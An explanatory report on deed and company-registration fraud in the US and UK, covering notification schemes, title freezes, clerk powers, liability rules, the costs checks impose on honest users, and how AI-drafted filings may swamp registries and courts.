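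Yufeng's 6,400 companies were easy to link because they all had the same registered agent, yet Yufeng was still in "good standing" on 13 July. A Colorado law that took effect on 12 August bans the use of a fraudulent entity as a registered agent and makes it easier for the state to flag and dissolve such entities.

### Writing to the real owner

Zack Baldwin found out that his home in Monte Vista, Colorado, had become the address of YRTYTDKUFYGS LLC when he received junk mail congratulating him on his new business. Tax Policy Associates has proposed that Companies House post a code to a new company's address and refuse to form the company until someone enters it, much as HMRC does when people register for self-assessment. Under a similar rule in Colorado, the letter would have reached Baldwin before the company existed.

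Notice works best when it goes to an address that was on record before the transaction, because an impostor will answer emails and calls to the contact details they supplied. For the Virginia plot, an estate agent or the builder could write to the address that receives the property tax bills and ask whether the owner wants to sell. Jones and colleagues recommend requiring estate agents to do this. Most of the advisory group agreed, but members representing estate agents said the requirement would be unnecessarily burdensome in some cases, and one preferred to include the practice in training. No state requires such a letter, so nobody has measured how well it works.

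A careful fraudster may change the owner's recorded address first. The study therefore recommends publishing the date of every change, which would give a title company reason to check an address that was changed three weeks earlier. The one dissenting member, who represented notaries, was willing to publish the dates but wanted the addresses protected.

California's SB 255 requires every county to have a notification programme running by 1 January 2027, according to LCW's *SB 255* (2025). After recording a deed, the county has 30 days to post a notice to the tax-bill address that was on file before the deed arrived (California Assembly Committee on Local Government, *SB 255*, 2025). Using the earlier address is sensible because a forger can't divert the notice by supplying a new address with the deed. But 30 days can give a forger enough time to move a buyer's money, and the county isn't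 liable if the notice never arrives.

Email alerts are faster, but owners have to sign up for them. Only 21 Virginia localities offered alerts in September 2025. The advisory group unanimously wanted more localities to offer them, though members disagreed about how urgent this was. Some also worried about the cost, which Jones and colleagues put at $10,000 to $100,000 per locality for two years. In Oregon, Multnomah County's *Property Recording Alert Service (PRAS)* warns users that its alerts don't prevent anyone from recording a document and that the clerk can't judge whether a document is valid.

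In England and Wales, an alert can reach property owners in time to stop a transfer. Today's Conveyancer describes owners who received an alert about an application to transfer their property, went there, and found the locks changed and a "For Sale" sign outside. HM Land Registry, which keeps the national register of land, then cancelled the application. Its free alert service has more than 900,000 live accounts, according to Solicitors Journal's *HM Land Registry achieves remarkable progress*.

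Philadelphia also emails notaries when somebody submits a document with their signature or stamp. This is one of the few controls that could expose a forged seal quickly, because the notary knows which deeds they notarized. Virginia's group endorsed the idea unanimously.

### Freezes, holds and limits

A title freeze would prevent anyone from recording a deed until the owner passed an extra check, much as a credit freeze blocks new loans. It would suit the owner of a vacant plot who has no plans to sell. Virginia's group generally liked the idea, but the study says it needs more legal work, and one clerk objected to the possible burden of looking up every deed in a separate database. A freeze also gives the fraudster a new target. If a county lifts freezes after a phone call and a scan of a passport, an impostor will make the call. (Private "title lock" services don't lock anything. They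 sell alerts like the ones some counties provide free.)

Delaying payment gives the owner time to respond to a notice. Virginia law lets bank staff delay or refuse a transaction if they believe in good faith that someone is exploiting an adult customer. That could help an elderly seller whom someone is coaching by phone, but it wasn't written for a builder who is about to pay an impostor. The builder could instead agree with the settlement agent to hold the money until the owner answers a letter.

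Holding $90,000 for ten days costs the seller about $123 in interest at 5% a year. If every seller had to wait and one sale in 1,000 was a fraud that the delay would stop, honest sellers would lose about $123,000 to save one buyer $90,000. The hold saves more than it costs only where it would stop a fraud in more than about one sale in 730. It therefore makes more sense for a vacant plot that a remote seller offers for cash than for an ordinary house, whose seller may need the money the same day to buy another.

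Limits on new accounts reduce what a successful fraud is worth. If each attempt costs $1 and 2% pass, a fraudster spends an average of $50 per success, so the bank would have to stop the fraudster from taking more than $50 out of the account to keep fraud from being profitable. Few honest customers want an account with that limit. A higher limit still reduces losses and gives the bank more time to notice odd behaviour, but it does little against a patient fraudster, who can behave well until the limit rises.

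### Whether a clerk may refuse

Other states besides Texas also let clerks do more than Virginia does. Jones and colleagues report that Ohio lets clerks refuse a document if they have reasonable cause to think it's fraudulent, but doesn't require them to investigate. The filer can challenge a refusal in court. In North Carolina, officials may refuse a suspicious deed after consulting the district attorney, and the law protects them if they act in good faith. Colorado relies on reports to the police instead of refusals.

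These powers help only when a clerk has a reason for suspicion, such as a misspelled name or a call from an angry owner, and a well-made forged deed provides neither. As an alternative, the study considers requiring whoever files a deed to certify that they have confirmed the owner's identity. Critics in the group pointed out that a person willing to forge a deed will also sign a false certificate, and that title examiners, who file most deeds, may never have met the seller.

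Another proposal would let only lawyers, banks, title companies and similar firms file deeds electronically, and require everyone else to file in person. In the cost model, this adds a visit for strangers and none for established firms. The group split over the proposal, and clerks doubted that anyone could enforce it because private companies run the electronic filing services.

In a pilot program from July 2023 to June 2025, Lee County, Florida, required people recording deeds to show government photo identification. The Fund's *Call to Action* says the rule covered the seller, the buyer and whoever presented the deed, and that the clerk could refuse a deed without the identification. The pilot covered about 95,000 deeds and led to two criminal cases and two civil ones, according to Fort Myers Beach Talk's *Pilot program to combat fraudulent property transfers completed* (2026).

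The county's clerk, Kevin Karnes, supports extending the programme but says four cases are too few to judge it. They also don't show how many forgers stayed away, sent in a forged licence, or moved on to one of Florida's 66 other counties. The identity documents were used in all four cases, so the programme has so far most clearly helped investigators.

### Who pays when a check fails

In US law, a forged deed generally transfers nothing, even if a clerk has recorded it. The real owner keeps the land but may need a court to confirm this, and a buyer who paid the impostor loses the money and doesn't get the land. Title insurance moves some or all of the buyer's loss to the insurer. Virginia's group unanimously backed faster court procedures, including a hearing within 14 days of an emergency order. It was less sure about guaranteeing victims at least $25,000 in damages, because some members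 doubted that anyone would find the fraudster. Florida has a simplified court form and a faster procedure for owners, who get back the rights they had before the fraud, according to the Florida Senate.

In England and Wales, the state compensates people who lose money when HM Land Registry corrects a mistake in the register. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports four payments for fraud in 2024–25, totalling £398,964, while the registry stopped fraudulent applications against property worth more than £59 million. These figures don't show what share of fraud the registry catches, because compensation can come years after the fraud and the larger figure is the value of the properties, not what their owners would have lost. But unlike Virginia's clerks, the registry has the power to stop fraudulent applications, and the compensation scheme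 gives it a financial reason to do so.

When a fraudster opens a false bank account, the loss often falls on somebody who never dealt with that bank. A US builder tricked into authorising a transfer, for example, usually can't recover the money from either the sending or the receiving bank. In the UK, since October 2024, banks have normally had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses for domestic payments of this kind, up to £85,000. Each bank pays half, which gives the receiving bank a direct financial reason to avoid opening accounts for fraudsters.

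Virginia notaries are liable for all damages from their official misconduct, but when the study came out they didn't need a bond, an outside company's guarantee that money will be available for a victim. California requires a $15,000 bond, which would cover a sixth of the loss on a $90,000 plot. A bond also doesn't help the victim of a forged seal, because the notary did nothing wrong, and it may not help the victim of an impostor who deceived a careful notary. The study also suggests making employers liable if they knowingly permit or fail to prevent a notary's misconduct. This might matter more than the bond, since the request for an improper stamp often comes from an employer.

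The more a party could lose to fraud, the more checking is worth paying for. Suppose one seller in 1,000 is an impostor, and an extra check costing $50 would catch 80% of them. For an insurer that would lose $90,000 on each fraud, the check saves an average of $72 per sale, so it is worth buying. For a notary who could lose at most $15,000, it saves at most $12 on average, which is less than its price. A notary who bears no loss would have only conscience and the risk of losing their commission as reasons to pay for it.

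### The bill for honest users

Liability can also make people too careful. An insurer that pays for every mistake may refuse sellers who live abroad or have unusual documents, because it loses one premium by turning away an honest customer but $90,000 by accepting an impostor. Estate agents in Virginia's group opposed mandatory identity checks partly because they feared being held liable for mistakes in checks they had done diligently.

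A required visit has similar drawbacks. If visits cost a bank's 100,000 honest applicants an average of $100 each, the total would be $10 million. People who live far from a branch, can't take time off work or find travel difficult would pay a disproportionate share. The British director might have to fly to Virginia to sell a plot that a local owner could sell in an afternoon.

Not all of Colorado's cheaply registered companies were fraudulent either. The state had a record 138,867 new businesses in 2023, according to Axios' *Colorado's business growth marred by fraud* (2024), and the $1 fee presumably helped some people start a real one. A fee meant to deter the person with 15,433 companies is poorly suited to someone starting just one. Charging more for each filing after the first few would work better, though the state would need to know which filings came from the same person.

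### More filings than anyone can read

Reviewers can also miss a fraud because they have too much to read. HM Land Registry (2026) receives more than 18,000 requests a day to change the register or create a new title, and prevented 63 fraudulent registrations in 2025–26. Assuming about 250 working days a year, that is roughly one prevented fraud for every 70,000 requests. If AI agents doubled the number of honest applications and the number of staff and frauds stayed the same, clerks would have half as long to check each application.

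Colorado had a backlog even before the latest wave. By December 2024, it had received more than 3,100 complaints about fraudulent registrations and processed 1,703 of them, leaving about 1,400 waiting. It marked the registration as fraudulent in 1,300 of the processed cases, or about three-quarters. Westword reports that one Denver address accounts for 12,238 companies in the 2026 lawsuits.

The best evidence that AI itself increases filings comes from US federal courts, where the filers are mostly real people with real complaints. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The average number of such cases per quarter rose by 55%, while the total number of civil cases rose by only 2.9%.

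Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints written without a standard form. About 14% of those filed after ChatGPT's release showed such signs, beyond the false-alarm rate in older complaints. These complaints contained more legal citations than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%). So a clerk can no longer treat a polished document as a sign that someone competent has thought about it. The study shows an association and doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

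According to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, a separate study by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that these cases now also involve more motions, and the two warn that easy filing "could overwhelm a system that depends on human judgment". The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* notes that the increase came despite a $405 filing fee. A fee high enough to exclude poor people may therefore still not keep the numbers down.

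Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy rely on unreliable AI-detection software and blame people for using the only legal help they can afford. The second objection applies to registers too, because an honest founder who uses an AI agent to file correct papers adds to the number of filings but has done nothing wrong.

Offices will probably respond by having software read most filings and refer a few to a person. Fraudsters can then keep submitting until they learn what the software accepts, unless the office limits how much an unproven filer may submit. A limit of ten new companies a day would have forced Yufeng to use 30 registered agents instead of one on its busiest days. Large formation firms would need an exemption, which would give fraudsters a reason to own such a firm.
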